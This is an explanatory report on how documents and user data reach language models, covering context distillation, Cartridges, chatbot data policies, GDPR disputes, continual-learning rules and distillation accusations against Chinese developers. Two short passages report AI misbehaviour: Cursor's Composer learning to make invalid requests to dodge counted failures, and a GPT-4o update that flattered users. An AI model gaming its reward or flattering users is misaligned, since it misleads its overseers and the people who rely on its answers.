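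These experiments used one older family of models and mostly nonsense words, which seemed to make long contexts harder to use. They are still good evidence that the two methods are not interchangeable. If the bridge article names the engineer before mentioning the cracks, a model fine-tuned only on that text may be unable to say who found them, while a model with the article in its context probably can. A developer who replaces training with retrieval may therefore get better answers about individual documents, as long as the system fetches the right ones.

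### Making a context last

An operator that receives thousands of questions about the same documents has a reason to avoid reprocessing those documents for each question. It can try to convert the context into a permanent form.

The theorem suggests one method. Instead of calculating a patch for each question, the operator collects sample questions and looks for a single patch, M, that comes as close as possible to the right result on all of them. If aᵢ is the attention output for sample question i without the document, and δᵢ is the difference the document makes, M should minimise:

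Σ ‖M·aᵢ − W·δᵢ‖²

Dherin and colleagues tried this on a one-layer regression model with up to 100 sample questions. With few samples, the patch worked well on those questions and worse on new ones. The gap narrowed as they added samples.

*Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of the method to the billion-weight Gemma 3. The method worked well for simple instructions. With patches made from ten examples, the model added or multiplied three single-digit numbers perfectly without being told which to do. But a patch for naming a country's capital reached only 47.6%, compared with 79.0% when the instruction was in the prompt.

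Storing new facts was harder. The researchers made up lists of key-value pairs, patched each list into the weights, and asked the model to look up entries. They worded the questions either as they had when making the patch or in a new way.

| Entries in the list | List in the prompt | Patch, same wording | Patch, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 83.3% |
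| 8 | 100% | 99% | 79.1% |
| 16 | 100% | 98% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 100% | 91% | 42.7% |

The patched model had learned partly what was on the list and partly how to answer particular questions. A model patched with the bridge article might complete "The engineer who found the cracks was" but fail to answer "Who inspected the bridge?" The method is training because it changes the stored weights, even though it needs no backward pass.

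Context distillation uses ordinary training to build a document's effect into a model's weights. One copy of the model, the teacher, answers questions with the document in its context. Training then adjusts the weights of a second copy, the student, which doesn't see the document, until its next-token probabilities match the teacher's. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used this technique in 2021 to make a model behave as if a long prompt about being a helpful assistant were always present. Unlike in distillation between companies, the teacher and student start as the same model.

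Cartridges, which Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues introduced in 2025, don't change the model's weights. A Cartridge is a much smaller replacement for the intermediate results that a model stores for every token of a document. To make one, the developer has the model generate conversations about the documents, then uses context distillation to adjust the numbers in the Cartridge. On tests with long documents, Cartridges matched the quality of ordinary prompting with 38.6 times less memory, and a server could produce 26.4 times as much text in the same time. For the 16-billion-weight example model described earlier, the stored results for a 100,000-token archive take up about 51 gigabytes. At the same ratio, a Cartridge would need about 1.3 gigabytes.

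A third approach avoids training for each new document. A developer first trains a generator network that turns documents into adapters, small sets of extra weights for a language model. The network can then make each adapter in one forward pass. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) built such a system, called Generative Adapter. When used to remember past conversations, it needed about a quarter of the computation and memory required to put the whole history in the prompt.

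| Method | What the operator keeps | Cost before the first question | How to remove the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document in the prompt | Nothing, apart from logs and caches | None | Leave it out next time |
| Fixed patch | Changed weights | Forward passes on sample questions and a calculation for each layer | Restore the earlier weights |
| Context distillation | Changed weights | Generating text and training on it | Restore the earlier weights or retrain |
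| Cartridge | A trained cache | Generating text and training the cache | Delete the cache |
| Generated adapter | A set of extra weights | One forward pass, once the generator exists | Delete the adapter |

Preparing a single article in advance can take a lot of computation. Suppose a developer generates 200,000 tokens of questions and answers about the bridge story and trains a model on them once. At 2 operations per weight per token for generating and 6 for training, this takes as much computation as reading the 1,000-token article 800 times. A Cartridge would take less, since the backward pass can skip the calculations for changing the model's weights. Either method makes more sense for a company's manuals or a newspaper's archive than for one story that readers will forget in a week.

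### What the equivalence means for rules

The theorem gives no reason to drop the distinction where persistence is concerned. Once the model has answered the resident's question, its weights contain nothing from the bridge article, and the next user gets the same model. The equivalent patch would have been useless for most other questions anyway. A fixed patch or a distilled model, by contrast, affects every later user.

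Cartridges are harder to classify. A developer makes one by gradient descent, but the model's weights never change. Under the IETF draft's definition of training, a court could reasonably find that a separate cache is not part of the model's learned parameters. Cloudflare's category for "inputting content" into a model fits loosely, because the Cartridge is made from the article and is not the article itself. So both sides could claim that the newspaper's licence supports them. A better contract would say whether the operator may keep trained caches and adapters, and require it to delete them when the licence ends.

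The theorem is even less informative about copying, because copyright law covers what someone copied as well as what the model outputs. Prompting and training both involve copying the article, whether or not the two models give the same answer. The equivalence is relevant where a rule depends on the answer. If a chatbot recites the article, the newspaper loses the same reader whether the words came from the context or the weights, so there is little reason to treat the two cases differently. A stored patch or Cartridge that can recite a text also raises the question the Munich court faced about song lyrics, and the court's reasoning would probably extend to a trained cache.

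The developer's objection is most persuasive for safety rules. If a document in the context lets a model give dangerous instructions, it doesn't matter to the public that the weights stayed the same. A company that tests a model without documents or examples could miss abilities that users can easily bring out by adding such material. Safety tests should therefore include the kinds of context that users can provide.

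The theorem shows that every context and question has a matching weight change, but not that every weight change has a matching prompt. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples may produce an ability that no prompt can, and anyone who has the resulting weights can use that ability without the examples. A regulator can therefore have good reason to require new tests after fine-tuning, even if the developer has already tested the original model with long, detailed prompts.

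## User conversations, memory and models that update after release

Suppose a resident tells a chatbot that a bridge is closed and asks for another route to the hospital where their mother has kidney dialysis every Tuesday. The company that runs the chatbot needs the message only to answer it, but may also keep it in a log, save part of it as a memory or train a model on it. The mother has never used the chatbot and hasn't agreed to any of this. Many companies promise some customers not to train on what they write, but that promise doesn't prevent a company from logging the message or saving part of it as a memory.

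### Where one message can go

The message first enters the model's context, which the system can clear after answering. The software puts the message back each time the resident continues the conversation. None of this changes other users' answers. A company that has promised not to train on user data can still do this, since the chatbot couldn't answer otherwise.

The company usually keeps the message on its servers too, so that the resident can reopen the chat and staff can investigate misuse. Reviewers may read it, and a court can stop the company from deleting it, even if the company has promised not to train on it. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased.

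A memory feature carries information from one conversation into another. The software might save a note that the resident drives their mother to dialysis on Tuesdays, then add it to the context when the resident asks for help planning a holiday. This is a kind of retrieval, so the model's weights stay the same, but the note can affect the answers the resident receives for years. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Gemini's Memory feature uses past chats to generate "personalized insights" and may draw on sensitive information in them. To stop Gemini from using something in a past chat, the user has to delete that chat, which the mother can't do because it belongs to the resident.

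A company could also train a personal adapter on the resident's conversations. In the most common design, LoRA, the adapter adds the product of two narrow tables, B and A, to a frozen table of weights:

adapted W = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With eight columns in B and eight rows in A, the adapter has only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024), Tan and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each user. Deleting the resident's adapter removes its effect, and other users never load it. Creating the adapter is training, but a company could argue that it has kept its promise because the shared model is unchanged, so a careful promise would mention adapters.

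If the message goes into the training set for the shared model, it can affect everyone who uses that model. As with the bridge article, one message will rarely leave anything in the model that another user could extract, but details that the resident repeats in dozens of chats might be extractable. A promise not to train on user data clearly covers this case.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise

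In 2025, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* gave existing users until 8 October to decide whether the company could train on their new and resumed chats and coding sessions. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. If a user agrees, Anthropic may keep the data for up to five years, and *How long do you store my data?* specifies that it does so in "de-identified" form. Users could still control whether Anthropic trained on their data when it revised its policy in July 2026, according to *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

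OpenAI trains on consumer conversations unless the user opts out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google's Keep Activity setting controls both whether chats can be used for training and whether they appear in the user's history. All three companies treat business customers differently, and Google sets out its business terms in the *Generative AI in Google Workspace Privacy Hub*.

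| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on consumer chats | Unless the user opts out | If the user allows it | While Keep Activity is on |
| What opting out covers | New conversations | Future training on old and new chats | Future chats, unless the user sends feedback |
| Private mode | Temporary Chat: no training, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days | Incognito: no training | Temporary chat: no training, kept for 72 hours |
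| Trains on business data | Only if the customer opts in | Only with explicit permission | Only with permission |

Anthropic tells users that opting out does not remove their data from models already trained or from training runs already under way. If the resident changes the setting the day after a run begins, the message may still influence a model that millions of people use.

Deleting a chat doesn't always delete every copy. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before contractors review them, and keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals. Anthropic normally clears a deleted chat from its servers within 30 days, but it may keep one for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as breaking the rules. If a Gemini user with Keep Activity off reports a bad answer, Google can still collect the last 24 hours of that user's chats and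 use them to improve its models.

Google's wording leaves two further gaps. Its settings don't stop it from anonymising chats and using the resulting data to improve its services. Even with Keep Activity off, Google also uses chats to protect itself and the public, for example by "updating safety classifiers and model filters". A safety classifier is a model with its own weights, but the notice doesn't make clear whether it counts as one of the "AI models" that Google promises not to train on these chats.

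For businesses, the main argument in 2026 was about logs. In June, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days and removed their "zero data retention" option. It had promised not to train on this data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that attackers can spread their work across many sessions and accounts, so checking each conversation separately and discarding it isn't enough. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an OpenAI manager's example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

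Banks, hospitals and law firms objected to the logs even though nobody was training on them. Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). Anthropic gave way in September with a new system that lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage, where Anthropic's software scans them and sends any warnings to the customer's staff. OpenAI had announced a similar system two weeks earlier. Neither company offered its system to consumers, who have less power to negotiate.

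### A second purpose for the same message

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company collect personal data only for specific purposes, and bars later uses that are incompatible with them. If a user sends a message to get directions and the company then trains on it, training is a second purpose, and the company needs a legal basis for each.

Google's legal basis for answering a user's question is its contract with that user. For improving its models, it is "legitimate interests", which doesn't require permission but requires the company to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned. For Memory, it is the user's consent. Google therefore asks users to agree to Memory, whose notes they can delete, but not to training, which they can't undo. Part of the reason may be that memory uses information about a known person to treat that person differently, while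 training combines the chats of millions of people. That difference is a stronger reason to require consent for memory than to allow training without consent.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, covered both training and use in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It told regulators to decide case by case whether the two are separate purposes. A company that relies on legitimate interests must pass three tests: its interest must be lawful and real, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. Regulators should also consider what those people could reasonably expect. The resident might have seen the training setting, but the mother has no relationship with the company.

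Information about her dialysis is also health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. The EDPB left such data out of its main analysis but pointed to a 2023 judgment against Meta. Under that judgment, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at that point, the ban on using sensitive data applies to the whole collection unless an exception covers it. Chat logs from millions of people will certainly include information about illnesses.

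The right to erasure lets people have their data deleted on certain grounds, for example if the company used it unlawfully or no longer needs it. This is fairly simple for logs and memories, but removing only a name may not be enough, because a chat about a closed bridge and a mother's Tuesday dialysis appointment could still identify her to anyone who knows the town. For model weights, the right depends on whether they contain personal data.

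### Does a model contain personal data?

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024) argues that large language models do not store personal data. It gives the example of an invented name, "Mia Müller", which a model processes as the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these identifies anyone, and the weights record only how likely one fragment is to follow another in a given context. The authority therefore argued that training turns information about people into general patterns. It also rejected a comparison with encryption, because no key can turn the weights back into the complete training data.

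The authority knew that researchers had extracted personal details from models, but thought this required skill, money and access to the training data to check the results. EU law counts information as personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful and reasonable means. On this view, the mother could demand that a company correct or delete a chatbot's answer about her, but she would have no rights over the weights.

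The EDPB disagreed five months later. It wrote that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if the weights look nothing like the original text. To call a model anonymous, a company has to show that each person in the training data is very unlikely to have their data extracted from the weights or revealed in an answer, even by accident. Regulators should consider the time and cost of extraction, the available technology, and who can access the model. A company needs stronger evidence for a published model than for one that only its employees can use. Output filters help keep personal data out of answers but don't help prevent its extraction from the weights.

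In *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) agree with the EDPB. They argue that all language models memorise some of their training data, so a model trained on personal data will have memorised some of it, and the GDPR continues to apply after training.

The argument from fragments would also apply to a text file, which stores "Mia Müller" as a series of code numbers, none of which identifies anyone alone. The file fixes the order of those numbers, while a model only makes some orders likely. This difference hardly matters when a model gives the right continuation a probability close to 100%, and the Munich court gave it little weight in the case about song lyrics. The extraction research that Cooper, Ahmed and colleagues published later also makes the "disproportionate effort" argument harder to defend, at least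 for text that appears many times in the training data. People also don't need the training data to check a sentence about themselves, and the engineer who found the cracks would know immediately whether the model had the story right.

Hamburg's description is more realistic for the mother, because if one chat mentioned her once, the weights probably contain nothing about her that anyone could recover. But the EDPB's test requires the risk to be insignificant for everyone, and users can get the birth dates of many politicians and actors from a large chatbot, so few general-purpose models are likely to pass. A model that fails would count as personal data, though not because of anything it contains about the mother.

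The disagreement matters most when a company has trained a model unlawfully. Suppose a developer trained on chats without a legal basis and then sold the model to a hospital. For Hamburg, the developer has broken the law but the hospital can use the model. The EDPB considers three situations:

- The model contains personal data and the developer runs it. The unlawful training may make the later use unlawful as well.
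- The model contains personal data and another organisation runs it. That organisation should have checked where the data came from, and whether a regulator or court had found a violation.
- The model is truly anonymous. The GDPR doesn't apply to running it, even though the training was unlawful.

In the last case the EDPB agrees with Hamburg about the result, but it wants proof that each model is anonymous, while Hamburg assumes that all of them are. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?*, a law firm's comparison of the Hamburg paper with an opposing view, points out that a hospital would need considerable effort to check how someone else trained a model. The hospital might only be able to ask the developer for documents and read them.

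If a regulator finds a violation, the EDPB lists remedies ranging from a fine to an order to delete the dataset or the model itself. Regulators must keep the order proportionate, and may consider whether retraining would solve the problem. Deleting a whole model because of one message would almost never be proportionate. The mother would more likely get a filter on the chatbot's answers, as she could also expect in Hamburg.

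### What has changed since 2024

In urgent proceedings in May 2025, a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users, accepting that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. The ruling supports training on public text more strongly than training on chats, because people tell chatbots things they would not post in public.

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case in which an EU agency had given a consultancy comments labelled with codes instead of names. The court held that such data can be personal for whoever can link the codes to names, but not necessarily for a recipient that can't. By the same reasoning, a hospital that runs a model could argue that the model's weights are not personal data for the hospital. That would be hard to show for a published model, since anyone can download it and test it for names.

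EU governments also want to amend the GDPR. In *Digital rulebook* (2026), the Council of the EU announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their position on the "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU data law. Cornelißen explains in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that a new article would expressly let companies use legitimate interests as the basis for processing personal data to develop and operate AI. Many already do, but whether the law allows it has been disputed. Because the article would cover both development and operation, the resident's message could have the same legal basis in training as in a log or a memory.

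The governments chose to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the text would leave the dispute between Hamburg and the EDPB unresolved. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the position to cause controversy, and the campaign group noyb calls the change "digital expropriation". None of it is law yet. Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the governments.

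### Weights that change while people use the model

In test-time training, a model's weights change while it is answering, rather than only when a developer trains a new version. Akyürek and colleagues tested this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), using puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule connecting a few pairs of coloured grids. For each puzzle, their program made extra practice problems by rotating, flipping and recolouring the examples. It trained a small adapter on those problems and used it to attempt the puzzle, then trained a new adapter for the next one. A model with eight billion weights solved 53% of the puzzles in a public test set, and accuracy was up to six times that of the same kind of model without this step.

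Other designs build the updates into the model. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun et al., 2024) replaces the growing store of intermediate results with a small network inside each layer. For each token it reads, the network takes one step of gradient descent to get better at reconstructing that token from a simplified version of it. As the model reads the resident's message, the small network's weights come to hold a compressed version of it. The next conversation starts again from the original weights.

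Test-time training counts as training if "training" means any change to the weights. But the resident has less reason to object to it than to a saved memory, because nothing remains after the answer unless the operator stores the changed weights. A contract that prohibits "any adjustment of model weights using customer data" could unintentionally ban test-time training while still allowing a permanent log.

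Products that learn from their users are a different matter, because everyone gets the new weights. Cursor, a code editor with AI features, described such a system in September 2025. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and handled more than 400 million requests a day at the time. Cursor treated each accepted or rejected suggestion as feedback for reinforcement learning. In a simplified example, the company gives the model 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and nothing for staying silent. If a programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average:

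0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model should therefore make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step, and about 33 million requests arrive in two hours at that rate. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them 28% more often.

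In March 2026 Cursor reported that it was training Composer, its coding agent, in a similar way, with each cycle taking about five hours. The training program at first discarded attempts in which the model made an invalid request to another program, so Composer learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting those attempts as failures.

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery. OpenAI had not caught the problem in testing before release, and a product that updates every few hours leaves even less time for such tests. Withdrawing consent is also less useful in these products, since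 each version starts from the weights of the one before.

### Rules for systems that continue to learn

The EU's AI Act has rules for systems that "continue to learn" after release, but only if they are "high-risk", such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 15(4) requires providers of these systems to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose a hiring tool learns from which applicants get interviews. If it wrongly ranks older applicants low, recruiters don't interview them, and the tool never receives the evidence that would correct it.

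Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must check that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called a conformity assessment. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Under Article 43(4), changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The hiring tool's provider could specify that it will retrain the tool every month on new applications, which results it will accept, and how it will test for bias by age and sex. Changing the tool to set salaries would be outside that plan. Whether someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties for it depends on a separate threshold, based on one third of the original training compute.

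These two articles don't apply yet. The part of the Omnibus that postponed the Act's deadlines took effect in July 2026, as Cornelißen notes. The articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, including hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in regulated products. Even then, they won't cover Cursor's editor or most general chatbots, which are not high-risk systems.

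The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the same idea to medical devices. In December 2022, Congress gave it clear authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device, and the agency published final guidance for AI software two years later. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make and sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing updates. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

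Suppose a manufacturer sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, and intends to retrain it every three months as hospitals buy new scanners. The plan might require each version to find at least 90% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans never used for training. The manufacturer could then release a version that finds 92% without a new application to the FDA, but couldn't release one that finds 88% at all. If the manufacturer wants the software to look for tumours too, it has to apply again, because the plan can't change what the device is for. A plan may cover changes for all hospitals or separate versions for different ones, and the guidance allows both automatic updates and ones that staff install.

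The FDA reads the plan before it authorises the device. In the EU, the providers of most listed high-risk systems, including hiring tools, will assess their own systems, so a provider could write a very loose plan and then approve it. A regulator might discover this only after something has gone wrong. The European rule gives companies room to improve their systems, but without inspections it won't work as well as the American one.

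### Should a memory count as a change to the system?

A memory can change a system's behaviour as much as retraining does. Suppose a manager tells the hiring tool that graduates of the local university have worked out well, and the tool saves a note of this. It then ranks those graduates higher for every job the manager fills. Applicants from elsewhere would lose the same interviews if the provider had trained that preference into an adapter. The theorem about prompts and weight updates supports this comparison for each ranking. When OpenAI investigated the flattering version of GPT-4o, it saw that saved memories sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A provider that tests only with an empty memory could miss such problems.

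The AI Act's wording is compatible with this view. The Act regulates AI systems, which include the software around a model. It defines a substantial modification by its effect on the system's compliance or purpose, without mentioning weights. The Act doesn't define "continue to learn", but its preamble refers to "self-learning capabilities" that allow a system "to change while in use". A hiring tool that saves notes about what managers like arguably fits that description.

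However, a note is much easier to control than a weight. The manager can read and delete it, and the provider can search its records for notes that mention age or universities. Nobody can inspect an adapter that way. A note also normally affects one user's results, while Cursor's updates reach every programmer who uses the product. If each saved note required a new assessment, providers would have to turn memory off. Users would then paste the same notes into every conversation, which would have the same effect but leave no record of it.

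The objection is a good reason not to assess every note, but it doesn't apply to the memory feature as a whole. A provider can test the hiring tool before release with a wide range of saved preferences, including discriminatory ones, and describe in its plan what the tool may remember. The limits on what it may remember should be stricter when people share a memory. If a company's 500 recruiters use assistants that read the same notes, one manager's remark about the local university can affect as many applicants as a new set of weights would.

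For privacy, a separate rule for training still makes sense. The resident can delete a note about dialysis, and the next answer will no longer use it. But once the company has trained on the message, the resident can only ask it to leave the message out of future training. The law should therefore require stricter permission for training than for saving a note, the reverse of Google's current practice. The mother can't see either setting, so she needs a limit on what the software may save or train on about people who aren't its users.

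## Distillation: training on another model's answers

In distillation, a user collects a chatbot's answers and trains another model on them. Suppose a newspaper pays for a chatbot to write short summaries of 5,000 of its articles. A year later, it trains its own small model on the articles and summaries, then cancels the subscription. The chatbot's owner sees the requests for summaries, which look ordinary, but not the training.

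AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Since February 2026, American developers and the US government have accused Chinese competitors of distilling American models on a huge scale without permission.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

A student model learns most from each token if it can see the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described the standard method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A model first gives each token i a raw score, zᵢ, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

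pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. It is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. Suppose the text so far is "The city has closed the", and the teacher considers only three words:

| Next word | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | 4 | 86.7% | 66.5% |
| road | 2 | 11.7% | 24.5% |
| school | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% |

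A student trained on the article alone would learn only that the next word was "bridge". The teacher's probabilities also show that "road" was a reasonable guess and "school" a worse one. The higher temperature gives these less likely words more influence on training.

The training program measures the gap between the teacher's probabilities, p, and the student's, q, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

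KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The result is zero when the two lists match. If the student still gives each word a probability of one third, the divergence at T = 2 is about 0.27. The full error usually combines this with the ordinary one from training on text:

L = α × T² × KL(p‖q) + (1 − α) × (−ln q(correct word))

The developer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1. The first term uses the raised temperature and the second uses T = 1. A higher temperature shrinks the first term's slopes in the backward pass by a factor of roughly T², so the program multiplies that term by T² to restore the balance between the two.

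Commercial services usually return only text, or at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Developers therefore use this method mainly with their own models or with models whose weights are published.

### Learning from text alone

When only text is available, the developer treats the teacher's answer as the correct one and fine-tunes the student on it. For an answer of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, the error is:

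L = −(1/n) × Σ ln q(yₜ | the question and the tokens before yₜ)

This is the usual training error, but the text comes from a model. If the teacher completes the sentence about the city many times, it will write "bridge" in about 87 of every 100 attempts and "road" in about 12. The student's average error over those attempts equals the KL divergence at T = 1 plus an amount that doesn't depend on the student. With enough text, the student can therefore learn the teacher's probabilities, though more slowly and with more noise than if it trained on them directly.

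A teacher can also grade the student's own answers, and the developer can use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. The student then learns from the teacher's grades, possibly without training on any text the teacher wrote.

### What 800,000 answers did for smaller models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a well-documented case of distillation along with R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples using R1 and its other models. Roughly 600,000 involved reasoning, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and factual questions. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on these examples, without reinforcement learning. The table shows results on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, and MATH-500, which has 500 easier problems.

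| Model | How it learned to reason | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | Mainly reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights | R1's examples | 72.6% | 94.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights | Its own reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% |
| Qwen, 7 billion weights | R1's examples | 55.5% | 92.8% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | R1's examples | 28.9% | 83.9% |
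| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | No special reasoning training | 9.3% | 74.6% |

The two 32-billion-weight models make the most useful comparison because both started from the same weights. On AIME, the one trained on R1's answers scored 25.6 percentage points higher than the one trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was the cheaper way to make a small model reason well, but that going beyond the teacher would still take stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning. These models are old, and mathematics suits distillation because a developer can check the final answers and discard the wrong ones.

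Far smaller collections can also be useful. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. They could reuse the data without paying OpenAI again. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

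In a controlled test in 2026, Niklaus and colleagues found that small models also did better when their training text included generated maths problems. The experiment measured the value of generated text in pre-training, so it can't show how much a large commercial model gains from a rival's answers.

### One exchange, two purposes

Each answer is inference for the teacher's owner and training data for the student's developer. The teacher runs forward passes, its weights stay the same and the customer pays. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion weights writes a 1,000-token answer, and a developer trains a student with eight billion weights on it once. Writing the answer takes about 200 trillion FLOP, and training on it takes about 48 trillion. The teacher therefore does most of the computation, although some of the teacher's computation can count towards the student's training under the European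 Commission's guidelines.

The purpose can also change after the exchange. The newspaper may have intended only to print the summaries when it requested them. A promise not to train on them would restrict what it did with them a year later, on its own computers, where the chatbot's owner couldn't see it.

Developers therefore look for suspicious patterns across many requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists huge volumes, repetitive wording and a focus on a few valuable abilities. But a university that tests a chatbot on thousands of similar problems may produce the same pattern. The US security agencies recommend that companies "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers, which is troubling because wrongly suspected university researchers could publish results based on deliberately worsened answers.

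### The accusations

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had exchanged more than 16 million messages and answers with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its figures for each company add up to about 16.55 million.

| Company | Exchanges | Share | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Coding and the use of software tools |
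| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Reasoning, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading and rewording politically sensitive answers |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. That is still 30 times the number of answers the Shanghai researchers selected, though a developer would probably discard some of the exchanges. Anthropic identified the companies from account records and other technical evidence, which it did not publish. OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month, and Lawfare reports that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries. Anthropic later attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

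On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published an advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that these companies had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy.

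Some details in the advisory are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek had released the first versions of R1 and V3 by January 2025, while GPT-5 came out that August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. Later versions of R1 and V3 might explain some of the list, but nobody could have distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under a permissive licence. These problems don't disprove the main allegation, but they are a reason not to rely on the individual entries.

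The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only the final training of V3, not earlier research. The distilled answers may have cost little. A billion output tokens would cost $15,000 at Claude Sonnet 4's list price of $15 per million. The larger saving comes from using a teacher model that another developer paid to build.

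China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

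In July the Commerce Ministry said that many American companies distil Chinese models. That may be true, but distillation is different when the developer allows it. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly permits people to train other models on its answers. Anthropic's terms restrict training on Claude's answers, and the company doesn't offer Claude in China.

### How much does distillation explain?

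Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and government records, and found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. It also reported that US officials warned at talks in Chengdu in July 2026 that some of this activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials defended the technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no firm commitments. An American official familiar with the talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

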